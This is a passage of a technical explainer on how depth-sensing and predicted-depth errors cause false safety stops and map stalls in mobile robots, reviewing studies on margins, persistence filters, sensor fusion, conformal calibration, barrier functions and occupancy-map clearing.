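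The best current evidence on how well models estimate distance from images comes from *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. An image counted as a failure if the model estimated distance to within a factor of 1.25 for fewer than half of its pixels, which is a lenient standard for a safety stop. The best model failed on 7.7 per cent of images, and the worst failure rate was 44 per cent.

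Nearly all the failures came from errors in scale. In 79 per cent of them, the model got the shapes and relative distances right but the overall scale wrong. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied each failed depth map by the ideal correction factor, 98 per cent of the failures disappeared.

Robots have an advantage because their designers know which camera they carry and can supply its properties to the model. The model MoGe-3 failed on 23.8 per cent of images when it had to estimate the camera's properties and on 7.7 per cent when it received them.

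The direction of the error depends on what is in the picture. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 models on recordings of boards with and without printed posters or patterned wrapping. On the printed boards, all 11 underestimated the distance, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. An error of that size would place a shelf 4 metres away at 1.7 to 2.2 metres, so a storeroom full of printed cartons could plausibly cause the false stop with no depth sensor involved. The recordings with and without posters also differed in camera movement, so the posters may not be the whole cause. The same models did well on an ordinary office filmed with the same equipment, so the camera was not at fault.

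Empty tables had the opposite effect, with most models overestimating distances. A robot arm had filmed the same scenes twice from identical positions, once with objects on the table and once without. The models' average failure rate was 49 per cent for the empty tables and 30 per cent when objects were present. On the ten empty-table images on which all 11 models failed, MoGe-2 overestimated the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 4.0. A robot that relied on it could drive into a bare table while the depth map showed ample room.

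Familiar objects in a cluttered room help predicted depth by revealing the scale, but clutter also adds edges that confuse stereo and time-of-flight cameras. A flying pixel affects one spot, whereas a scale error in predicted depth makes the whole room appear nearer or farther. The scale error often lasts as long as the view stays the same, so a persistence filter cannot remove it.

In principle, one known length in the scene is enough to correct every distance in the image. A robot could use its camera's height above the floor or the reading from a single laser rangefinder, but it would have to repeat the correction as the view changes. On one set of scenes, MoGe-2 was almost unbiased on average but still failed on 19 per cent of images, because it underestimated distances in some and overestimated them in others, and no fixed correction could fix both errors.

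A model that does well elsewhere can also fail on unfamiliar scenes. Metric3D-v2 failed on 99.9 per cent of the images in that same set, where its distance estimates were consistently about one and a half times too far. On five of the other six sets, its scale was nearly unbiased. Testing a model in one building may therefore reveal little about how it will perform in another.

Mirrors cause another error, because the reflected room looks like real space. In *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* (2025), a competition on transparent and reflective surfaces, the three best single-image methods estimated distance to within 5 per cent for more than 85 per cent of the pixels on such surfaces. That was a large improvement on the previous year, but the best entries still did poorly on mirrors and water. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested depth networks on photographs of real mirrors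 and corrected the scale of their estimates using the area outside each mirror. Even then, the error was on average larger inside the mirror than outside on 69 per cent of images, and it reached 5.5 times the error outside. A robot should not rely on any of these networks to stop it before a mirrored wall.

The following table lists the main errors by method.

| Method | Cause of error | Direction | Usual remedy |
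|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo | Small disparity errors | Either, growing with the square of distance | Wider gap between lenses, higher resolution, larger allowance |
| Stereo | Repeated patterns | Either, often by metres | Projected dots, comparison with neighbouring areas |
| Stereo | Plain surfaces | Missing or random readings | Projected dots indoors, learned matching |
| Stereo and time-of-flight | Object edges | Usually between foreground and background | Removing edge pixels or repairing them from a colour image |
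| Time-of-flight | Phase wrapping | Too near | Second frequency, brightness check |
| Time-of-flight | Multipath interference | Usually too far | Software correction |
| Lidar | Late echoes | Too near | Varying the interval between pulses |
| Lidar | Bright reflectors | Slightly too near, and too wide | Correction for signal strength |
| Lidar | Dust and steam | Too near, or nothing behind the cloud | Using later echoes |
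| Lidar | Mirrors and glass | Too far, or a phantom elsewhere | Reflection filters such as MirrorGuard, ultrasonic sensors, film on glass |
| Predicted depth | Wrong scale | Too near on printed boards, too far on empty tables | Known camera properties, one known length in each view |
| Predicted depth | Mirrors | Usually too far | A second sensor that does not rely on light |

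## How a wrong distance becomes a wrong stop

Because the controller acts on the nearest pixel, a single severe underestimate can stop the robot. A depth map of 640 by 480 pixels contains 307,200 distances. If each pixel had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false reading inside the trigger distance, the chance that a frame contained no such reading would be 0.999999 to the power of 307,200, or about 74 per cent. The other 26 per cent of frames would stop the robot. At 30 frames per second, that means about eight false triggers every second. Reducing this to one an hour would require a chance per pixel of about 3 in 100 billion. A test of a thousand frames yields about 300 million readings, far too few to confirm a rate that low.

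Real errors are rarely independent, because bad pixels tend to clump, for instance along the edge of a chair. If they always came in groups of ten, the same number of bad pixels would spoil about 3 per cent of frames instead of 26. But ten neighbouring pixels at the same false distance look much more like a real object than a single one does, so software has more trouble rejecting them.

### What a safety margin costs

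Smaller errors can also cause false triggers when an object is only slightly beyond the trigger distance. Suppose a shelf is 2.0 metres away and the readings are normally distributed around that distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the trigger distance is 1.57 metres, the storeroom figure before allowances, a reading has to be at least 0.43 metres too short to cause a false trigger, which happens about once in 100,000 readings.

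But 1.57 metres is also the shortest distance at which the robot can stop in time for an approaching person. When the person reaches that distance, half of the readings will be slightly too long, and the robot will keep moving. Adding a 0.3-metre margin cuts the chance of missing the person to about one in 740. It also brings the trigger distance to within 0.13 metres of the shelf, so about one reading in ten causes a false trigger.

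| Margin | Trigger distance | False trigger for a shelf at 2.0 m | Missed reading for a person at 1.57 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 m | 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.1 m | 1.67 m | 0.05% | 16% |
| 0.2 m | 1.77 m | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 m | 1.87 m | 9.7% | 0.13% |
| 0.4 m | 1.97 m | 38% | 0.003% |

With this sensor, no margin makes both errors rare, but a suitable margin can if the sensor is more precise. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 metres, a margin of 0.2 metres gives a false trigger about twice in a million readings and a missed reading about three times in 100,000.

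The percentages apply to single readings, and a robot takes 30 a second. Because one bad reading is enough to stop the robot, a false-trigger rate of 1.1 per cent would stop a robot facing the shelf after about three seconds on average. A missed reading does less harm if the errors are independent, since the robot takes another reading 33 milliseconds later. The margin is mainly for overestimates that last, such as those from a camera that reads 0.2 metres too long in every frame.

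Safety laser scanners need a margin as well, because they measure distance with some error. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organisation, says users must add the supplement the manufacturer specifies. It also notes that detection zones in practice sometimes have the wrong dimensions.

In an empty hall, a larger margin causes almost no false triggers because nothing is just outside the trigger distance. In a cluttered room, there may be ten objects about two metres away. If the errors in their measured distances are independent, a margin of 0.2 metres produces a false trigger in about 10 per cent of frames, and a margin of 0.3 metres in about 64 per cent. Driving on doesn't help, because a carton three metres ahead will be two metres ahead in a second. The designer then has to either accept a robot that keeps stopping for furniture or reduce the margin in a room where people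 are already hard to see.

### Persistence filters

Most false readings in the examples so far last for a single frame, and a persistence filter easily removes them. Suppose 1 per cent of frames contain a false near reading. A robot that stops after one bad frame would have about 1,080 false triggers an hour. If the filter requires three bad frames in a row and the errors are independent, the chance falls to one in a million, and the robot has about one false trigger every nine hours.

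The filter has to wait for two more frames, or 67 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 6.7 cm. The delay is longer when the sensor misses the person in some frames, because each miss restarts the count. If the sensor detects the person in 70 per cent of frames, three detections in a row take 6.4 frames on average, compared with 1.4 for a single detection. During the extra 0.17 seconds or so, the robot and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s come 0.43 metres closer.

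Certified scanners use the same method. The S300 safety laser scanner always requires at least two scans and has a basic response time of 80 milliseconds, according to SICK's *Operating Instructions S300* (2020). Users can raise the number of scans to 16, and each extra scan adds 40 milliseconds, for a total of 640. The additional 0.56 seconds would increase the storeroom robot's required distance by 1.46 metres. A long filter can therefore cause the false stops it is meant to prevent, because more of the furniture falls within the larger trigger distance.

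A filter can also require several bad pixels in the same frame. With the one-in-a-million error rate from earlier, two neighbouring pixels would both be wrong about once in 1.6 million frames, or every 15 hours. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a rule of this kind. A neural network estimates how much of the space around the robot is occupied, and the robot stops if the estimate for its stop zone exceeds 0.1 per cent. An outer zone slows it to 70 per cent of normal speed. Small objects may not trigger a stop. In a zone of one cubic metre, 0.1 per cent is a litre, about twice the volume of a hand, although on a coarse grid the hand would register as larger. The paper presents the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

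All these gains depend on errors being independent from one frame to the next. Suppose 1 per cent of frames are still bad, but each bad frame has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 1,080 bad frames an hour then come in about 108 runs, averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 81 per cent last at least three frames, so the filter lets through about 87 false stops an hour instead of 0.1. Many depth errors persist like this, especially in cluttered rooms. A wire shelf that causes a wrong stereo match in one frame will probably cause the same one in the next, because the shelf and the camera have barely moved.

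*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested how braking controllers respond to lasting errors. It simulated a car in six kinds of traffic, with 120 runs of each, then repeated the scenarios with errors modelled on known lidar attacks. The emergency brake was set to act when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. Without injected errors, the car braked in 6.1 per cent of runs, always for a real hazard. The paper also reports that the shortest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with a brake that acts below 1.2.

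When the car overestimated distances by 20 per cent, it braked half a second late on average in motorway driving, and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7 per cent of runs. Underestimating distances made emergency braking 46.2 per cent more frequent and reduced the average speed in stop-and-go traffic by 8.1 per cent.

Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before braking reduced this false braking by 63.7 per cent, far less than the 99.99 per cent calculated for independent errors. The reduction is consistent with how long the phantoms lasted, since 72.6 per cent of those that caused braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds and a three-frame filter could do little about the rest.

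Real objects that vanished from the data were more dangerous. When the car ahead disappeared from the lidar data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of motorway runs ended in a collision, because the controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared. A persistence filter would make this worse by delaying the brakes further. Ganiuly and colleagues had more success with a rule that slows the car whenever detections become unstable. It cut the collision rate to 9.4 per cent and added 6.8 per cent to the average travel time. The experimenters introduced the errors themselves, so the percentages measure how the controllers react to such errors, not how often a real sensor makes them.

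### Combining two sensors

A robot with two sensors can be set to stop if either reports an obstacle, or only if both do. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames, misses a real obstacle in 1 per cent, and errs independently of the other. The table also includes a majority vote among three sensors.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
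| Stop if either of two reports an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Stop only if both report an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Stop if at least two of three report an obstacle | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Stopping when either sensor reports an obstacle makes missed obstacles a hundred times rarer than with one sensor, but it doubles the false alarms to about 2,150 an hour at 30 frames per second. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms to about 11 an hour, but it misses twice as many obstacles as one sensor would. The "either" rule is the natural choice when a missed stop could injure someone, but it also stops the robot most often in a cluttered room.

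As with persistence filters, shared errors remove most of the benefit. If a fifth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, the rule that requires agreement gives a false alarm in about 0.2 per cent of frames, twenty times the figure in the table. Two identical stereo cameras side by side may both mismatch the same wire shelf. A stereo camera and an ultrasonic sensor are less likely to fail together, since a repeated pattern does not affect the echo. Sensors can also miss the same obstacle. Two optical sensors may both fail to detect a glass door because light passes through it, and the "either" rule would then not stop the robot.

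### Watching only the robot's path

A robot can avoid many false stops by ignoring objects it is not going to hit. Which objects it ignores depends on the shape of the monitored region, and that shape can cause false stops even if every distance is correct. Taiwo and Ekechi demonstrated this in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), using recordings of 898 pedestrians in three outdoor scenes. They placed simulated stationary robots among the pedestrians and tested a rule that ignored depth and used only a person's sideways distance from the robot, as seen by the camera.

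The sideways distance is never greater than the full distance, so with exact positions the rule could not miss anyone inside the threshold. But it also stopped the robot for people far ahead of it or behind it. Even with exact positions, only 5.6 to 31.9 per cent of the stops were necessary, depending on the scene and threshold. Robots spent 22 to 52 per cent of the time stopped with nobody inside the threshold.

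*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) uses a corridor that follows the vehicle's planned path. The software traces the vehicle's four corners along the path, so the corridor includes the extra width the body sweeps in a bend. It discards lidar points outside the corridor.

This corridor was tested against two simpler regions in a simulation. The vehicle approached a cylinder at the outer edge of its path at up to 30 km/h, on straight roads and in bends. A parallelogram in front of the vehicle eventually included the cylinder in every trial, but often too late, and the vehicle hit it in 36.1 per cent of trials. A strip traced by only the two rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.74 per cent of trials. With the full corridor, the vehicle detected every cylinder and hit none.

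Pan and colleagues then tested the decision to brake for an object inside the corridor, with 200,000 simulated trials for each of two situations. When the vehicle followed another that braked, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions (0.05 per cent). It did much worse when a small target, about the size of a pedestrian, crossed the vehicle's path, failing to brake for 24.20 per cent of 34,663 avoidable collisions. It also braked unnecessarily in 1.12 per cent of the 71,497 crossing trials that would have ended without a collision.

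Much of this difference comes from a deliberate choice to avoid false stops. The lidar scans ten times a second, and most of the braking rules require two or three consecutive scans, so each additional scan delays braking by 0.1 seconds. Once the software has a stable track of the target, it no longer brakes just because something is in the corridor, but only when a collision looks urgent. Pan and colleagues accept the missed stops because their system is a last-resort backup to a main driving system, which should already have reacted to most pedestrians. The same settings would not be justified for an indoor robot whose safety layer is its only protection.

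A corridor also excludes a person standing just beside it until that person steps in, so it has the same weakness as the narrow protected area in the storeroom aisle.

### Margins that depend on uncertainty

A fixed margin is too large when the sensor is working well and too small when it isn't. If the software can estimate its own error, it can adjust the margin. A common rule subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, σ, from the measured distance, and stops the robot if the result is below the trigger distance. With a multiple of two, a reading of 2.0 metres counts as 1.8 if σ is 0.1 metres, and as 1.0 if σ is 0.5.

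Taiwo and Ekechi tested this rule with distances estimated from a single camera. In one scene, their best method located people with a typical error of 0.59 metres. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the margin reduced missed dangers from 56.7 to 37.9 per cent and raised the false-stop rate from 0.47 to 3.27 per cent. A poorer method had a typical error of 1.72 metres. The margin reduced its missed dangers from 90.3 to 51.5 per cent, but the false-stop rate rose from 0.62 to 12.51 per cent because the robot allowed for the greater uncertainty by stopping more often.

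A margin cannot help when the robot has no distance estimate. The detector found only 43 per cent of the pedestrians in that scene, and the robot proceeded whenever it had no estimate. Missing estimates accounted for 33.0 of the 56.7 percentage points of missed danger. By contrast, SICK's *safeHDDM*, a white paper on scanning technology, explains that a safety scanner dazzled by other light triggers an emergency stop even if it has detected nobody. This is safer, but a depth camera that followed the same rule would stop the robot whenever a blank wall left a hole in the depth map.

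For predicted depth, the software can estimate uncertainty by comparing views. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) describes a method that measures how much a network's current prediction differs from its earlier predictions of the same place. It runs at 30 frames per second on a small robot's processor. Errors that change from view to view show up quickly, but errors in scale take longer. If a network halves every distance while the robot moves at 1 m/s, a wall appears to shift by only 1.7 cm between successive frames. The disagreement reaches half a metre only after the robot has travelled a metre, and by then it may already have made a false stop.

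#### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets a margin from recorded errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve. An engineer collects n errors in situations where the true distance is known and sorts them from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance that the next error will exceed the margin. With 99 recorded errors and an α of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. To guard against missed stops, the engineer can count only overestimates of distance.

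The number of recorded errors limits how small α can be. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which uses the method to predict how obstacles will move, gives the minimum as 1/(n + 1) for n recorded errors. A guarantee of no more than one miss in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 recorded errors. The guarantee also covers only one prediction. To cover 20 future steps with a total risk of 5 per cent, the designer has to calibrate each step to 0.25 per cent, which makes the margins larger.

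The main assumption is that the new error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. A delivery of printed cartons could change those conditions overnight. Careless data collection could also break the assumption, because a thousand consecutive frames of the same wall may contain only one independent error.

In *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), Dixit, Mei and colleagues avoid the problem with consecutive frames by counting each room once. Their four-legged robot uses a neural network that draws boxes around chairs. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they measured how much the boxes had to grow to cover every chair from every sampled viewpoint. For 85 per cent confidence in a new room, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 metres on each side. The enlarged boxes around two chairs 1.4 metres apart would leave no gap between them.

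The robot recovers much of this space as it moves, because it treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it that way. This rule is acceptable here because the guarantee covers all the views in a room together. Otherwise, it would be dangerous, since one bad view could make the robot treat a real chair as empty space.

Dixit and colleagues tested the robot in 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room, and it stayed safe in 90 per cent of them. A comparison method that averaged errors over viewpoints enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials that used it. The results support the method, but a guarantee with 85 per cent confidence still allows a failure in about one room in seven, and it covers only stationary obstacles.

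Adaptive versions update the margin while the robot is running. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this for a robot in a crowd and bounds how often the margin fails in the long run. The robot can correct the margin because it soon observes where each person went. A robot that misjudges the distance to a shelf gets no such feedback unless another sensor also measures that distance.

#### Barrier functions

A trigger distance makes the robot either drive on or stop. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest acceptable distance. The controller then requires:

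rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the constant γ. If γ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when h is 1 metre and up to 0.5 m/s when h is 0.5 metres. It has to stop approaching when h reaches zero. A brief false reading may therefore slow the robot without stopping it, provided h stays positive.

If the true distance could be up to 0.3 metres shorter than the measured one, the controller can subtract that amount from h. With a measured h of 0.5 metres, the robot may then approach at no more than 0.2 m/s, and it halts when the measured h is still 0.3 metres, so the subtraction again gives it a margin. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a general version for systems with a known limit on measurement error. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and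 colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on a Segway with a stereo camera.

These methods become harder to use as the possible error grows. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several in 1,000 simulated drone flights at each error level. At the larger of the two levels tabulated, an ordinary barrier function led to collisions in 17.7 per cent of flights, and a recent adaptive version in 15.7 per cent. Another method required each command to be safe for every position the drone might be in. It led to no collisions, but 2 per cent of flights ran out of time. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or right, no single turn is safe in both cases, and the drone hesitates.

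Rober and colleagues propose two compromises, neither of which caused a collision or a timeout in those flights. They also tried one of them on a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted by up to 18 per cent of the distance travelled, and deliberately added a further 15 cm error. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven of ten with an ordinary barrier function. Ten trials of each are too few to establish which is safer, because if both were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary barrier function about one time in ten.

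In these trials, the researchers set the error limit to cover both the drift and the error they had added. With a real camera, no one can be sure that a limit covers every error. The striped shirt that makes a person at one metre appear to be at four would require a limit of three metres, and a robot that allowed for that everywhere would hardly move indoors. A conformal margin can supply a smaller limit that holds with a stated probability. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) combine conformal margins with a barrier function in simulation. They enlarge each obstacle by a conformal factor before applying the barrier function, and warn that coverage may fall short of the stated probability when the calibration set is small.

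False obstacles remain a problem even for a barrier function that models them. In simulations with many false alarms, *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) found that the safety value spiked often and occasionally fell below zero.

### Scoring errors by the braking they cause

Counting false detections says little about how much they disrupt a vehicle. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate the braking that each error would demand. For a stationary phantom at distance R, a vehicle with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of:

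a = v² / (2(R − vt))

The score for a phantom, an object the software detects that isn't there, is the average deceleration the car would need to stop before reaching it, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. For example, a car travelling at 8 m/s with a phantom 25 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would need to decelerate at about 1.4 m/s². The score for a real object that the software misses is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss.

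Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three detection systems on two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. An error's duration often mattered more than how much braking it required at any moment. One phantom lasted 39 frames, or about 19 seconds, and never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but its score reached 7.2 m/s, equivalent to losing 26 km/h of speed.

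The scores can also reverse a ranking based on counts. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint system produced 40,172 phantom cars and AB3DMOT produced 36,239, but AB3DMOT's total score was about 50 per cent higher because its phantoms lasted longer or required harder braking. A third system, BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, had less than an eighth of CenterPoint's total.

The scores are not actual losses of speed, because the calculation uses a recording in which the car never slows down. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, which is more speed than any car could lose. The software also ignores lanes when it decides which objects the car might hit. About 90 per cent of the missed cars with critical scores on nuScenes were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify a vehicle as safe.

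An indoor robot with a fixed trigger distance needs a different score. For the storeroom robot's phantom at 1.7 metres, the formula gives a required deceleration of only 0.33 m/s². If the phantom lasted one second, its score would be 0.33 m/s, well within the range that Kaul and colleagues class as safe. The robot would still have braked at 2 m/s² and stopped half a second later, because its controller brakes for any obstacle within the trigger distance, however little deceleration the obstacle requires.

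## How false obstacles build up in an agent's map of a cluttered room

A false reading that lasts one frame may stop a robot only for a moment. If the robot also records the reading in a map, the false obstacle can remain there long after the reading ends.

Robots commonly use an occupancy map, a grid of cells each marked free, blocked or unknown. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* traces the idea to a cheap sonar rangefinder developed for Polaroid cameras. Its beam was 30 degrees wide, or about 1.6 metres across at three metres, so a single echo could not pinpoint an object. The researchers therefore divided the space into cells and combined evidence from many echoes for each one.

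*Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989) gives each cell in the map a probability of being occupied, which starts at 50 per cent and rises or falls with every reading. Software usually stores this probability p as log(p / (1 − p)), so that each update is an addition. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013), an open-source mapping library, adds 0.85 to a cell's total when a laser beam ends there and subtracts 0.4 when a beam passes through. A cell counts as blocked when its total is above zero.

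This arithmetic counts every reading as new evidence, even when the same mistake recurs. Suppose a wire shelf causes the same false stereo match for ten seconds at 30 frames per second. The 300 readings raise the cell's total to 255, and it then takes 638 clear readings, or about 21 seconds, to bring the total below zero. Hornung and colleagues cap the total at 3.5, so nine clear readings are enough.

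Other maps delete obstacles by age. ROS Index's *Spatio-Temporal Voxel Layer* describes an add-on that does this for ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software. The add-on's developer suggests keeping obstacles for 5 to 15 seconds in the local map that a robot steers by, and for 15 to 45 seconds in the map of the whole site. The timer eventually removes any false obstacle that the sensor stops reporting, but it also removes a real carton from the map if the sensor points away from it for long enough.

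Some maps never delete obstacles, so false ones accumulate. If one pixel reading in a million is falsely near, a camera with 307,200 pixels produces about 550 false readings a minute at 30 frames per second. If each fell in a different cell 5 cm wide, one minute of false readings would block 1.4 square metres of floor. The robot loses more space than this because it needs room for its whole body. For a robot with a radius of 18 cm, one isolated false cell rules out about 0.14 square metres, 56 times the cell's area.

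False obstacles in the map can halt the storeroom robot in two ways. If the safety layer uses the map, a false obstacle inside the trigger distance causes a false stop. If only the route planner uses it, false obstacles can block routes until none are left and the robot stalls. This stall is neither a safety stop nor a task stop. A mistaken task stop, such as stopping at the wrong object, is a separate problem. Raising the trigger distance or lengthening a persistence filter in the safety layer does not fix a stall caused by blocked routes.

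### How small errors close a map

In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied stalls in agents that search unfamiliar buildings for an object such as a chair. The main test used 1,000 simulated searches in 36 scenes. An agent succeeded if it declared a stop within a metre of the right kind of object.

Two existing systems, VLFM and L3MVN, were tested with depth predicted by the model Depth Anything 3 instead of measured by a sensor. VLFM's success rate fell from 68.2 to 10.8 per cent, and L3MVN's from 63.2 to 29.2 per cent.

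The predicted depth was fairly accurate, with a mean relative error of about 10 per cent overall and 6.7 per cent in the median frame. An error of 10 per cent would make the storeroom shelf appear at 3.6 metres instead of 4.0, still well beyond the 1.9-metre trigger distance. Depth maps that cause few false stops can therefore still leave a robot unable to plan a route.

To find out why, Huang and colleagues followed VLFM's path in 120 of the searches and built its map twice from the same camera positions, once with predicted depth and once with sensor depth. VLFM explores by heading for frontiers, the boundaries between free and unknown space. With predicted depth, the map lost every frontier in 114 of the 120 searches, in half of those cases during the agent's initial turn on the spot. In 108 searches, false obstacles enclosed the agent, typically in an area of 6.5 square metres. With sensor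 depth, the map never lost every frontier, and false obstacles never enclosed the agent.

The false obstacles were mostly extensions of real ones. Of the extra blocked cells, 68 per cent lay within 25 cm of a real obstacle, and fewer than 1 per cent were more than a metre from one. Most came from blurred edges between near and far surfaces, or from surfaces mapped slightly too near or too far.

Suppose a shelf is three metres away and successive predictions place it at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 metres. A map that keeps every prediction shows an obstacle 40 cm thick. If similar errors extend the obstacles on both sides of a 70 cm gap by 20 cm each, only 30 cm remains. The simulated agent is 36 cm wide, so the planner treats the gap as closed.

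The agent then cannot correct the mistake. It would have to look from somewhere else to see that the gap is open, but the planner will not send it anywhere else because the map shows no way out. L3MVN uses a different map and planner, and it often stops because it can find no path to any of its exploration targets.

### Clearing the map and moving on

ERA, the system that Huang and colleagues built, lets later views remove obstacles. Each cell has an evidence score e between −3 and 3, which starts at zero. The cell is blocked if e is above zero. The score changes as follows:

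- If the cell appears to contain an obstacle, e becomes the smaller of 3 and max(0, e) + 1.5.
- If the cell appears to be free, e becomes the larger of −3 and e − 1.5.
- If the agent doesn't observe the cell, e stays the same.

The table follows one cell in a gap that the depth model at first shows as blocked.

| Observation | Evidence score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Unknown |
| Obstacle | 1.5 | Blocked |
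| Obstacle | 3 | Blocked |
| Obstacle | 3 | Blocked |
| Free | 1.5 | Blocked |
| Free | 0 | Free |
| Free | −1.5 | Free |
| Obstacle | 1.5 | Blocked |

Two clear views in a row open the cell, however many times the agent saw an obstacle there before. The rule favours caution, because a single obstacle reading closes the cell again even if it has long been clear. This happens because the rule resets any negative score to zero before adding 1.5.

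Within a single frame, an obstacle reading overrides a free one. Hornung and colleagues had used the same rule in OctoMap because a laser sweeping a flat surface at a shallow angle can mark a cell as occupied in one scan line and free in the next. Without the rule, the map would have holes in real surfaces.

ERA also uses the agent's own movement as evidence. After every update, it resets to −3 every cell the agent's body has crossed, since the agent could not have driven through a solid object. If the agent tries to move forward but travels less than 10 cm, ERA marks the spot ahead as blocked, and camera readings cannot clear that mark.

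Clearing helps only if the agent can get a new view, so ERA considers any place in known free space, not just frontiers, that it can reach by a route of 0.5 to 8 metres. It favours places that would let it see more unknown space, places in areas it has not covered, and places where earlier images seemed related to the target. Long routes, tight spaces and repeated visits count against a place. If no candidate offers a view of unknown space, the agent still goes to one, because looking at a false obstacle from a new angle may remove it. It gives up only if three full turns on the spot produce no candidate.

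Huang and colleagues added these two changes to the older systems without altering their depth predictions, object recognition or motor control.

| System | Depth sensor | Predicted depth | With clearing | With clearing and new viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 68.2% | 10.8% | 50.7% | 61.7% |
| L3MVN | 63.2% | 29.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |

Making VLFM slower to give up accounted for a small part of its recovery, raising its success rate to 17.7 per cent without any change to the map. Discarding unreliable pixels before they reached the map was a simpler remedy and achieved 42.2 per cent. This filter produced a large gain, but errors that pass through it stay in the map permanently.

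The full ERA system succeeded in 70.1 per cent of searches with predicted depth and 70.7 per cent with a depth sensor. Huang and colleagues also tested ERA with parts disabled, which is a better comparison than ERA against VLFM because those two systems also use different models to recognise objects. When they turned off the clearing of blocked cells, ERA's success rate fell to 13.9 per cent. When they removed the extra viewpoints and restricted ERA to frontiers, the rate fell to 32.6 per cent with predicted depth but only to 66.2 per cent with a sensor, so the extra viewpoints matter mainly when depth is unreliable.

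The results also held with VGGT, a less accurate depth model. ERA succeeded in 69.5 per cent of searches with it. For this task, accurate depth seems to matter less than the agent's ability to undo its errors.

### Checking before a task stop

An agent that has found a likely target still has to decide when it has arrived. Huang and colleagues found that distance estimates from nearby views have nearly the same error, so averaging them may help little. When two camera positions were 18 to 50 cm apart, the correlation between their errors was 0.87.

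If two readings have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ) / 2). Averaging therefore removes 29 per cent of the error when the readings are independent (ρ = 0), but only 3 per cent when ρ is 0.87. Most of the shared error is in scale, and multiplying the whole depth map by a single factor would remove 72 per cent of it in the median frame.

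Moving closer works much better. The error on the target's surface was about 4 per cent of the distance, so the median error fell from 18 cm at 3.5 to 4 metres to 3.8 cm at 0.5 to 1 metre. ERA therefore replaces its estimate of the target's position with the latest reliable one instead of averaging them. It makes a task stop only if all of these conditions hold:

- The target appears to be less than 1.05 metres away and lies within 16 degrees of straight ahead.
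- The agent can currently see it, and it looks at least as much like the goal as like any similar kind of object.
- Enough of its surface is visible, with little conflict or uncertainty in the depth readings.
- An earlier view from at least 18 cm away agrees with the current one.

An earlier view from only 18 cm away is weak evidence about distance because the errors in the two views are so similar. It is more useful for detecting when the agent is looking at the wrong object, which is also the more common problem. Huang and colleagues examined every step at which the agent was close enough to consider stopping. Stopping would have failed in 0.3 per cent of the steps where the agent was looking at the right object and 78 per cent of those where it was looking at another object. The wrong-object steps accounted for 97 per cent of all potential failures. Near the goal, the agent was looking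 at the wrong object in 11.5 per cent of the steps that passed the depth and two-view checks, compared with 32.7 per cent of those that failed them.

Removing the final checks lowered ERA's success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, while no longer updating the target's position lowered it by 1.9. An agent that has to stop within a metre of a chair to complete its task can also succeed despite distance errors that would be unacceptable in a safety stop for a person.

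### Real obstacles that disappear

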